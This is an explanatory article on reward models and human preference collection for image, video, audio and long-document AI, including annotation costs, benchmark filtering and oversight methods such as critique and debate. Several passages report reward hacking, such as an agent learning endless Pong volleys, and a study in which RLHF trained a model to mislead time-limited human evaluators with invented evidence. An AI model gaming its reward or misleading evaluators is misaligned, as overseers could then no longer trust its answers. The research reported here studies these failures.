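# Reward Models and Preference Data for Long-Context and Multimodal AI

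## What is a reward model, and what changes when the input is an image, a recording or a very long text?

A reward model is a model trained to score AI outputs in place of a human judge. Nobody knows how to write a program that defines a helpful and truthful answer, or a picture that matches a request, but people can compare two attempts and say which is better. A reward model learns from many such choices to give higher scores to the attempts people would pick, and it can then score far more responses than any team of people could read. The method matured on short text, and developers now also apply it to models that take in images, recordings and book-length documents, and to models that produce pictures, video and sound.

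*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that most later work copies. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 language model on them. Contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Finally, it adjusted the model that produces the responses, called the policy, so that its outputs earned high scores from the reward model. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

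### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one labelled as preferred and the other as rejected. Researchers ask for comparisons because people find them much easier to give consistently than absolute scores, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. On their simulated robot tasks, a model that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores.

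A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links comparisons to numbers. If a reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle. The gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Training fits the formula to the labels by minimizing a loss. For each pair, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the person made.

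Suppose the preferred response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is about 0.69 and the loss is about 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the probability of that choice would have been 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss over the dataset, and a badly mispredicted pair has a larger effect on them than a pair the scores already order correctly.

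The probability and the loss depend only on the gap between the two scores, so 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same results as any other pair 0.8 apart. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore means little on its own, and pairwise training doesn't justify comparing it with a score on a different prompt. The formula also overstates how reliable annotators are, since it implies that they almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random.

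Adding an image hardly changes the mathematics. When the prompt includes a picture, the score depends on the picture, the question and the answer together. When the picture is the response, the score depends on the text prompt and the picture. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had annotators rank the four to nine images that accompanied each prompt, split every ranking into pairs, and trained on the same loss. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, instead asked people to mark each image "good" or "bad" and trained their reward function to predict the mark. That worked because the standard is fairly clear for prompts like theirs, such as "two green dogs". They expected rankings to be more useful for artistic or open-ended requests.

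### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model, which much of the literature calls "discriminative", outputs a single number for each response. Its builders usually start with a language model and replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that turns the model's internal representation into a score. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, did this with a vision-language model, which is a language model with an added image encoder.

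A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and writes out a judgment. In *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), the model receives instructions, the input and both responses, and produces the letter A or B. Training raises the probability of the letter that matches the human label. Newer versions write out their reasoning before giving the letter. An AI judge works in much the same way, but it is a general model with suitable instructions and no special training for judging.

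Whether a scalar or a generative reward model is better depends on the use. A scalar model takes little compute to run, but it reduces a judgment with many aspects to one number. *Z-Reward* (2026) lists this as a weakness, along with the risk that a policy learns to exploit the scorer. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that in some reasoning settings generative models typically do better than scalar ones built from the same base model, but score more slowly. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. On RewardBench, a standard text benchmark, a scalar model with 27 billion parameters picked the preferred response 93.8% of the time, while the paper's own generative model, with 8 billion, did so 87.2% of the time. On RM-Bench, which penalizes models that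 are swayed by style, the scalar model scored 67.3% and the generative model 75.7%. The two models also differ in size, base model and training data, so these results can't establish which type is better.

A person can check the reasons that a generative reward model writes, but even plausible reasons may be rationalizations of a choice the model made on other grounds, such as length. When Chen and colleagues trained a generative model only to reach the right final verdict, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but its accuracy on the individual criteria it had listed, measured against references drawn from human feedback, fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rewarding the individual judgments as well brought the two figures to 76.2% and 63.4%, and guiding the model's choice of criteria during training raised them further, to 76.7% and 65.8%.

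### What the score is for

The classic use of a reward model is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, for example, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises without producing the behavior people wanted.

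Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. They need a different training method because they do not supply the likelihoods that the usual algorithms require. Xu and colleagues found that the reward model could tell good images from bad ones after about 30 of 40 steps. They picked a random step after that point, scored the image predicted at that step, and passed the correction directly back to the generator.

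In best-of-N, the policy generates N responses to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, trained a reward model to flag sentences that an image does not support, then used it to choose among 64 descriptions from a vision-language model called InstructBLIP. In human evaluation, this cut the rate of hallucination (statements the input does not support) by 55%. Choosing among 16 descriptions from each of two other models cut their rates by 15% and 57%, so the reward model also helped models other than the one it came from, though unevenly. The drawback of best-of-N is that every answer requires generating N responses.

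A reward model can also choose the preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. Developers sample several responses to a prompt, score them with the reward model, and take a high scorer as preferred and a low scorer as rejected. DPO then trains the policy directly on these pairs, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model in the training loop. It makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, and uses the change in likelihood as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the procedure to ordinary supervised learning.

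### How images, recordings and long documents enter the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers. An image encoder cuts a picture into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each. Another layer converts those lists into the format of word tokens, so the language model can process picture and text as one sequence. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, used pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and an encoder with 14-pixel patches, which makes a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. A separate encoder processes sound in short slices, and video usually enters as a series of still frames. The reward model can't use details that the encoder fails to capture, which is partly why Sun and colleagues gave theirs a higher-resolution encoder.

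A reward model's entire input has to fit in its context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. A book of 100,000 words takes up roughly 130,000 tokens. Ten minutes of video, at one frame a second and 576 tokens a frame, would take up about 346,000, so video models compress or skip frames. Comparing long responses takes even more tokens, since a generative reward model that compares two generated videos needs room for both.

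### Judging an answer about an image, and judging an image

Researchers divide the tasks into understanding and generation. In understanding tasks, the input includes the image, recording or document, and the response is text about it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a photograph, the question "What is the attire of the kayaker?" and the answer "Yellow". In generation tasks, the input is a description, such as a request for a picture of a cat, and the response is the picture. The same split applies to video and sound, where a model may answer a question about a recording or produce speech or music.

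Answers about images and generated images need different kinds of checking. A judge checks an answer about a photograph against the photograph. A generated picture has to match its description and also avoid faults that the description doesn't mention. Xu and colleagues list distorted or duplicated limbs among these faults, and had annotators rate fidelity and harmlessness as well as the match with the prompt. Such labels also show which prompts generators handle badly. In the data of Lee and colleagues, annotators marked 61% of images "bad" when the prompt specified a number of objects, but only 21% when it specified a color. Editing needs some of each kind of checking, because a judge must compare the result with the instruction and with the original picture, whose other regions should stay unchanged.

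Reward models for generated images may also become less accurate as image generators change. ImageReward agreed with human choices 65.1% of the time on its own test set, where chance would give 50%. On the newer images in *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026), it agreed 54.0% of the time. Some of that drop comes from the harder test, since Hu and colleagues removed pairs on which nearly all of a panel of AI judges agreed.

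### From video games to photographs

Reward models of this kind began with video clips. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts, and InstructGPT extended it to general instructions in 2022. In February 2023, Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on labels for about 27,000 generated images. ImageReward, released that April and trained on 137,000 expert comparisons, was the first general-purpose reward model for text-to-image generation. *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024) describes two others from 2023, the Human Preference Score and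 PickScore, whose developers gathered choices through a public web application. Gunjal and colleagues published their hallucination scorer for text about images in August 2023. In September, Sun and colleagues presented LLaVA-RLHF, the first vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, using 10,000 human preferences that cost $3,000.

### Errors that only the input reveals

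In one test, Sun and colleagues asked models for the gender of the person riding the motorcycle in a photograph, although the motorcycle was parked and nobody was on it. One model answered that the rider was a woman, and another that the rider was a man. Both answers are fluent and could be true of some other photograph, so a reader who has only the text cannot catch the mistake. The annotator has to look at the photograph, and the reward model has to use it. Sun and colleagues instructed annotators to choose the response with fewer hallucinations relative to the image, and to consider helpfulness only if the responses tied on hallucinations.

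The problem also occurs in plain text, where a summary can misreport its source. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its outputs on tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text, compared with 21% for InstructGPT, the model they trained with human feedback. An annotator can quickly reread a short passage, but an image holds far more detail than the question asks about. Hu and colleagues point out that images are also hard to verify automatically, unlike mathematics or code. A reward model can fail even when it receives the image. Sun and colleagues' first reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, and Li and colleagues found that such models often rely on patterns in the text alone.

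Preference labels are also limited by what annotators notice. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces from their robot tasks because a person watching the clips could not see those forces, and so could not express a preference about them. A label on a long report or recording has the same weakness if the annotator skipped the page or minute that mattered. Checking everything takes time. In the same study, contractors needed three to five seconds for an average pair of clips, and beyond the shortest clips the time grew roughly in proportion to length. An annotator comparing two different one-hour recordings would need two hours just to play each one once.

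## How are human preferences collected for images, video and audio?

In the basic method, as with text, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most projects add steps because people miss details, disagree about what matters and sometimes have no clear preference. Those steps affect what a reward model can learn from the labels and how reliable the labels appear. For example, Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2), a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, filters its pairs both before and after people judge them.

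### How MMRB2 went from 5,900 pairs to 3,000

MMRB2 contains 1,000 preference pairs for each of four tasks. Three involve generated images: making a picture from a description, editing a picture, and producing a mix of text and pictures, such as an illustrated how-to guide. The fourth is visual reasoning, which has its own procedure.

For the three image tasks, Hu and colleagues first removed easy pairs. Nine AI judges, ranging from small open models to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time because judges tend to favor one position. The researchers removed a pair if at least 90% of its 18 verdicts (17 or more) favored the same response. Nearly every reward model gets such pairs right, so they do little to show which models are better.

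Professional annotators, hired through the data company Surge AI for $85 an hour, judged the remaining pairs. Three annotators rated each pair without knowing which models had produced the responses. They first graded each response separately, for example on how faithfully it followed the instructions, and then gave an overall preference on a 7-point scale. This produced about 17,700 ratings of 5,900 pairs.

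Hu and colleagues then dropped every pair whose highest and lowest ratings were more than 4 points apart. They also dropped pairs with an average rating between 3.0 and 4.0, which they took as a sign of real uncertainty, and pairs where the majority vote was a tie. They kept 1,000 pairs per task, about half of the total. Annotators agreed on these pairs 95.6% of the time, not counting ties, with little variation between tasks.

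The reasoning problems have correct answers, so annotators judged one response at a time and marked whether its reasoning was sound. A preferred response had the right answer, and none of the three annotators found a major error in its reasoning. A rejected response either had the wrong answer or reached the right one through reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed. The 95.6% figure does not cover this task.

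### What 95.6% agreement means

Dropping the pairs on which people disagree raises the agreement rate even if nobody judges any better. Suppose three annotators each independently pick the better response 75% of the time. Any two will agree on 62.5% of pairs, and all three on about 44%. If we keep only half of the pairs, taking all the unanimous ones and then enough two-to-one splits to reach half, any two annotators will agree on about 92% of the pairs we kept.

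MMRB2's filter is less direct than this because it uses the spread and average of the ratings. A pair with ratings of 2, 6 and 6 can pass. Hu and colleagues may also have dropped some usable pairs to reach a round 1,000 per task. The agreement rate on all 5,900 pairs was therefore almost certainly below 95.6%, but the published figures don't show by how much. The annotation vendor also reviewed disagreements and corrected some judgments, which would raise agreement further.

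The first filter has the opposite effect, because the AI judges had already removed obvious pairs, on which people would nearly always have agreed. The remaining 5,900 pairs were therefore harder than a random sample of what image generators produce. Together, the two filters select pairs on which people agree and AI judges do not. The best AI judge matched people on about 76% of pairs, and this selection probably makes the gap between them look wider than it would on unselected pairs.

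Keeping only decisive comparisons is reasonable for a benchmark, because a test needs answers that are clearly right. But a Bradley-Terry model trained only on decisive comparisons can't learn which calls are close, even though it can represent a close call as a probability near 50%.

### Recording reasons and corrections

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had annotators write down the reasons for their preferences, which a vote alone doesn't record. Each annotator saw an image or video, a question, and answers from three or four models. They scored every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image or video, and ethics, and explained the scores. They then ranked the answers and explained the ranking. Four answers ranked without ties yield six pairs, so about 30,000 questions produced more than 120,000 pairs.

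This took more than 50 annotators two months. The 9,575 image questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each on average, so they alone must have required nearly 1,300 hours. Eight experts checked the work periodically, and annotators redid low-quality samples. These checks can catch careless labels, but they do not measure how often two people would independently choose the same answer.

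Zhang and colleagues also turned ties into preference pairs. When all the answers to a question were equally poor, annotators wrote a correct one to serve as the preferred response, which keeps questions that no current model can answer in the dataset. When the answers were equally good, annotators deliberately added errors to create a rejected response. These added errors are riskier, since they may not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own, and a reward model could learn to recognize the added errors instead.

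*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) collected corrections instead of comparisons. Annotators saw an image, a prompt and a single response, and rewrote only the parts that the image contradicted. If a response mentioned three cups and the photograph showed two, the annotator would change only the number. The corrected version became the preferred response and the original became the rejected one.

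Yu and colleagues reasoned that the difference between two responses has three parts: the quality people care about, shallow features that happen to correlate with it in the data, and random variation in wording. Two separately written answers differ in all three respects, so a reward model or policy can learn from the wrong difference. When an annotator corrects an answer instead, little changes besides the error. Annotators also don't have to choose between two long answers with different strengths and flaws, a choice they often disagree on.

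The dataset covers about 1,400 prompts. The responses average 64 words, and annotators corrected an average of 2.65 segments in each. Of the corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers and 10.0% attributes such as color. Training on this data with a version of DPO that gives extra weight to the corrected segments, together with training on an ordinary dataset of questions about images, reduced the share of responses that people judged to contain hallucinations from 74.7% to 55.5%. Training on the image questions alone reduced it to 65.1%.

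The model that Yu and colleagues trained, Muffin, reached the same hallucination rate with 200 corrections as with 2,200 overall comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF, the dataset of Sun and colleagues. This suggests that corrections are far more efficient, but they were also made to Muffin's own responses. The comparisons involved responses from a different model, according to the survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025). Training on a model's own mistakes may account for part of the advantage.

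Images, video and audio are also hard for annotators to correct. An annotator can replace a wrong word in a text in seconds, but can't easily repaint a six-fingered hand or re-record a line of dialogue.

### Beauty, faithfulness and other conflicting criteria

Annotators comparing generated images often have to choose between a picture that looks better and one that contains more of what the prompt requested. To study how people weigh the two, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (*What Makes a Good Generated Image?*) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of images from 14 open models. Each rater gave an overall preference and compared the images on aesthetics, visual artifacts, anatomy, composition, style and the presence of the requested objects. The overall preference correlated strongly with aesthetics and with every other attribute except the presence of the requested objects.

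Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that this attribute may be relatively unimportant to people. But however much people care about it, the correlation would also be weak if both images usually contain the requested objects, because the attribute would then rarely separate them. Either way, a reward model trained only on such overall votes gets a strong signal about beauty and a weak one about missing objects.

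Only one person rated each pair, so Parthasarathy and colleagues could estimate agreement among their raters only indirectly, from the ratings that each image model received. They also wanted to know whether using only AI researchers had biased the results, and compared a subset of the ratings with ratings from college students. One of their measures of agreement between the two groups was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

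kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 depending on the attribute, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement looks much weaker by this measure than 95.6% suggests, although the raters used a five-level scale, which leaves more room to differ than a choice between two responses.

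Criteria can also conflict when people compare written answers about images. One answer may be brief and accurate, while another describes the picture more fully but gets a detail wrong. For *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), nine computer science PhD students judged such pairs on one criterion at a time. The criteria for open-ended questions were completeness, visual detail, freedom from hallucination, expressiveness and clarity. Reasoning problems had a separate set of five, including logic and conciseness. The students first labeled 20 practice examples and discussed their differences. Three students then judged each pair and wrote a short justification for each choice. They could declare ties in fewer than 10% of cases.

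Average kappa was 0.718 on open-ended questions and 0.805 on reasoning problems. If annotators chose each response equally often and never declared a tie, a kappa of 0.718 would mean that two of them agreed about 86% of the time. That is high given that Xiong and colleagues had used three AI judges to remove pairs with an obvious winner. A narrow question probably helps people agree, but so do practice and shared expertise, and the study did not test them separately.

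The final benchmark has 425 prompts with 1,425 judgments and took 289 hours of work. In 315 of the 425 cases (74%), at least two criteria favored different responses. This share is higher than is typical because Xiong and colleagues deliberately kept pairs with conflicts. Still, they had selected only 707 pairs for annotation, so at least 315 of those, or about 45%, had conflicts. When two responses are close in quality, the "better" one often depends on which criterion the annotator considers more important.

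An overall label does not record that choice, and a reward model trained on overall labels may improve on some criteria and not on others. Xiong and colleagues tested R1-Reward, a judge fine-tuned from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On open-ended questions, it judged visual detail more accurately than the original model (60.7% compared with 51.7%) but expressiveness less accurately (55.4% compared with 64.1%).

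One solution is to tell annotators which criterion comes first, as Sun and colleagues did when they put hallucinations ahead of helpfulness. Another is to collect a separate preference for each dimension, as was done for VideoReward, a 2025 reward model for generated video. For example, a clip with crisp frames and jerky movement can win on visual quality and lose on motion. Developers can then decide how much weight to give each dimension, and change the weights later without paying for new labels. The drawback is that annotators have to make several decisions about every pair.

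### Video with sound

*VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a cheaper compromise for clips that a model generates together with their soundtrack. Annotators watch two clips made from the same prompt, choose the better one, and mark which dimensions decided their choice: match with the prompt, consistency between sound and picture, audio quality, video quality, completeness, or "other". Huang and colleagues avoided numerical scores because people use the same scale differently. They collected 9,146 labeled pairs for training and 1,150 for a benchmark. "Other" was the sole reason in only 10 of the training pairs, so the named dimensions covered nearly every decision, although a ready-made list may also lead people to fit their reasons to it.

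People have to judge a clip's video and audio together, because neither one alone would reveal a mismatch between them. A clip with a sharp picture and clean sound is still bad if the footsteps come half a second late or cheerful music plays over a funeral.

The training pairs are difficult by design, since each consists of two attempts by the same model at the same prompt. In a pilot study, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same clip as the human annotators in 60% of 200 such pairs, and in 80% of 200 easier pairs made by models of clearly different quality. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. If two people agreed on 65% of the hard pairs, 60% would be close to the best possible result, but if they agreed on 90%, Gemini would be missing much that people notice.

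Sound also makes comparison slower. People can look back and forth between two pictures or watch two silent videos side by side, but they have to listen to two soundtracks one after the other. Huang and colleagues based their prompts on real clips of 5 to 10 seconds. If the generated clips were about as long, playing both clips in all 9,146 training pairs once would take 25 to 50 hours, and checking lip movements or a brief glitch usually takes more than one viewing. With one-minute clips, a single pass would take about 300 hours. Short clips reduce viewing time, but preferences about them can't show whether a story still makes sense after two minutes.

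### Votes from the public

Arena, a website that ranks AI models, gets its labels from visitors, who enter their own prompt, see responses from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. The section for questions about images had collected 668,987 votes on 98 models by 20 February 2026 (Arena, 2026). The company has also trained a reward model for generated images, using more than 3 million preference pairs, about 25 times as many as MM-RLHF contains.

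Visitors receive no training, and usually only one person votes on each pair, so there is no agreement rate to compare with MMRB2's. Arena analyzed more than 4 million prompts and concluded that vague or malformed ones can distort its image rankings. Ties are ambiguous because a visitor may consider both responses good or both bad. Preferences also change over time as people come to expect more, so Arena combines older votes, which provide breadth, with recent ones.

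Arena uses its reward models to estimate a new model's rank before enough people have voted. To check these estimates, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The resulting ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. But a ranking averages over many comparisons, so it can be accurate even if the reward model often mispredicts individual votes.

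Arena reports that its image reward model scored more than 9 percentage points higher than any other scalar reward model for generated images on MMRB2, which tests models on individual pairs. Arena trained the model on votes from visitors who had no instructions, whereas paid professionals labeled the test pairs using detailed criteria. Large numbers of casual votes evidently contain much of the same information as careful ones, at least for pairs on which the professionals agreed. It is less clear whether the advantage comes from the number of votes or from the prompts, which real users wrote for their own purposes.

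## How can people judge responses to documents too long to read?

Reading one long prompt can take an annotator most of a working day. An input of 128,000 tokens is roughly 96,000 words, which takes 400 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. At $85 an hour, the rate for MMRB2's annotators, one reading costs about $570, so having three annotators judge a single preference pair would cost about $1,700. A dataset with 30,000 questions, as many as MM-RLHF has, would cost about $17 million if each question were about a different document and only one annotator read each document. Developers can spread the cost of each reading by asking for several comparisons per document.

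Even these figures may be too low. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the people hired for the study took over 12 hours on average to read a book.

Some projects limit reading time instead. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which collected judgments of answers to legal questions, asked annotators to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. Some evaluations came with documents of more than 100 pages, which annotators could skim or search. At 240 words a minute, a person can read 4,800 words in 20 minutes, or 5% of a 96,000-word document. Annotators comparing two answers also couldn't declare a tie, even if they felt they were guessing, so a label from someone who never found the relevant page would look the same as a well-informed one.

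### What people miss under a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people judge answers when they can't finish the text. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. They taught a small language model, Llama-2-7B, to pick one of two answers and argue for it, then trained it further with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers it gave to 250 questions before and after the reinforcement learning. The evaluators could see the passage but had three minutes, about a fifth of the time needed to read it. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

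The reinforcement learning barely changed how often the model was right, but people became worse at judging its answers. With a reward model trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena, their error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. With one trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the first reward model and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the second. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

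Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of this increase to flaws in the training setup. The reward model never received the passage, and the policy received only its opening, which in more than 86% of cases contained too little information to answer the question. The policy could therefore earn more reward mainly by sounding convincing. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer account of the same work, reports that accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training after the critics gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and changed the prompts. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%. The critics tested only the Chatbot Arena setting and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld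 the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

The critique casts doubt on the size of the increase, but even before any reinforcement learning, people with the passage in front of them misjudged more than 40% of the answers.

Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) measured how well people answer questions about much longer texts. Their benchmark, *LongBench v2*, has 503 questions with four options each, about documents with a median length of 54,000 words. The 24 reviewers, chosen partly for their fields of study, could search the files and could give up after 15 minutes. They answered 53.7% of the questions correctly and gave up on 8%, so they got about 38% wrong. In preference data, wrong answers do more harm than abstentions, which developers can discard.

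Reviewers were much more accurate when they could search for the answer than when they had to combine sources. They correctly answered 89% of questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant, but only 36% of questions that drew on several documents. On sets of academic papers and sets of government reports, they scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The median time on multi-document questions was only 6.1 minutes, so many reviewers evidently settled on an answer long before the time limit, perhaps because they received a flat fee of 25 yuan per question.

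The 53.7% accuracy underestimates how well people would do on ordinary questions, because Bai and colleagues paid a bonus for difficult ones and sent back any that a reviewer solved within three minutes. But reviewers rejected only 7% of submissions as too easy, so that rule alone can't explain most of the errors. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as documents got longer. It was 47.2% for documents under 32,000 words and 53.7% for those over 128,000, although the mix of tasks differed between the two groups.

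### Summarizing a book piece by piece

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI collected preferences about book summaries from people who had not read the books. Their program cut each book into about 200 pieces of around 600 tokens, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each piece. The program then joined neighboring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group. After about three rounds of joining, one summary covered the whole book. At each step, the model also received summaries of earlier parts as context. Annotators chose the better of two summaries from a single step, so they needed to read only that step's input, which was either a piece of the book or a set of summaries.

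Annotators took about 2.5 minutes to read a piece of the original text and 1.5 minutes to make each comparison. Reading a whole book and writing a summary took more than 50 times as long as one of these tasks. But this approach saves time only if annotators check just a sample of the pieces. A 128,000-token document contains about 213 pieces, and reading every piece and comparing two summaries of it would take 14 hours, twice as long as reading the document from start to finish. Training on the annotators' choices improves a model's summaries in general, but it does not verify the model's summary of any particular book.

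Wu and colleagues tested the final summaries by having two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of it. Over 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5 out of 7, and over 5% scored 6. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people.

An annotator who has read a short passage can easily spot an invented event or a wrong name in its summary, but mistakes that depend on the rest of the book are harder to catch. One model, given only the passage in *Pride and Prejudice* where a character asks for another's hand for a dance, summarized it as a marriage proposal. Summaries can also lose details that matter only in combination. Each sign of a character's growing resentment may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the resentment is missing from the final summary that people judge.

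Errors also carry over from one level to the next. Annotators judged each summary against the text in front of them, so if that text was a faulty summary, they treated its mistakes as facts. Wu and colleagues wanted annotators to consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, but their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Models that can read a whole book remove this obstacle. But an annotator who opens the book only when something looks wrong will not notice a detail that every summary left out.

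### Quotations and separate claims

If a response quotes the document, the annotator knows where to look. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested whether excerpts help people judge answers. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 words. Some workers had only the story. Others also had one to three short excerpts supporting each answer, which they could click to see in context. A third group had the story, the excerpts and a written argument for each answer. Excerpts made workers more accurate and cut their median time from 69 to 54 seconds. Adding the arguments brought no further gain.

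These workers had excerpts that experienced writers had picked to support both the right answer and the wrong one, but a single response usually quotes only what supports it. Software can expose invented quotations by checking whether they appear word for word in the document, but a genuine quotation can still mislead. Wen and colleagues found that their model sometimes supported wrong answers with real fragments of the passage, which made the answers hard to reject even for evaluators who checked. Similarly, a contract summary could quote the termination clause exactly but omit an amendment 80 pages later that replaces it.

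Splitting a response into separate claims lets annotators check statements that come without a quotation. They usually need only one passage to confirm a claim, but they have to search the whole document to establish that nothing supports it. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), annotators marked errors in short texts written from longer descriptions, and only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks. When experts reviewed 20 annotations for each type of error, slightly over half of the marked parts contained no error. The researchers suspect that annotators marked facts as wrong when they couldn't quickly find them in the source. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the problem would be worse with a book.

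Wu and colleagues also had annotators highlight inaccurate, incoherent or incomplete parts of summaries, but in a brief experiment, training on these highlights first did not improve their reward models.

Checking a response's claims one at a time also misses facts that the response omits. Annotators could instead start from a list of the document's important facts and check whether the response includes each one. Someone has to read the document to write that list, but developers can reuse it for every response to the same prompt, which spreads the $570 over many comparisons. Neither method works well for a theme that builds up gradually, since no single passage establishes it.

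### Critiques written by a model

An AI model can read the whole document and write a critique of the response, so the annotator only has to check the critique. This can reveal omissions. For example, if a contract summary leaves out an amendment on page 212, the critique can cite that page, and the annotator can confirm the omission in a minute or two. When a fact is spread across the document, the critique can list the pages to compare.

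Annotators who only check a critic's findings learn nothing about the errors it overlooks. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset in which people check AI judges' critiques of agents' work, includes only records in which a judge flagged at least one error. This spared annotators the slower job of evaluating the other records from scratch. Researchers can use such data to measure how often a critic raises false alarms, but not how many flawed records it misses. To estimate that, people would have to examine a random sample of unflagged records in full. Reading 100 documents of 128,000 tokens each would cost about $57,000.

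*LongBench Pro* (2026) uses a similar division of labor to build test questions for texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Models draft questions and reference answers and explain their reasoning, then experts verify the drafts and fix the faulty ones. This costs less than having experts start from scratch, but an expert who follows the model's reasoning may not look for contrary evidence elsewhere in the text. Wen and colleagues note that most research on AI assistance for evaluators has not tested it on the subtle, misleading errors that people most need help with.

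### Debate before a judge who has not read the text

A critique can be misleading, so debate adds an opponent. Two debaters who have read the document defend different answers, and a judge who hasn't read it decides between them. Supporters expect this to favor the truth if refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Each debater also has a reason to present evidence that the other left out.

The first tests on QuALITY were discouraging. After finding that one round of arguments did not help, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges had up to five minutes with the story and the excerpts. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

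In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with judges who had no access to the story. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software verified and highlighted. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate, compared with 74% when they consulted a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer in half of the cases.

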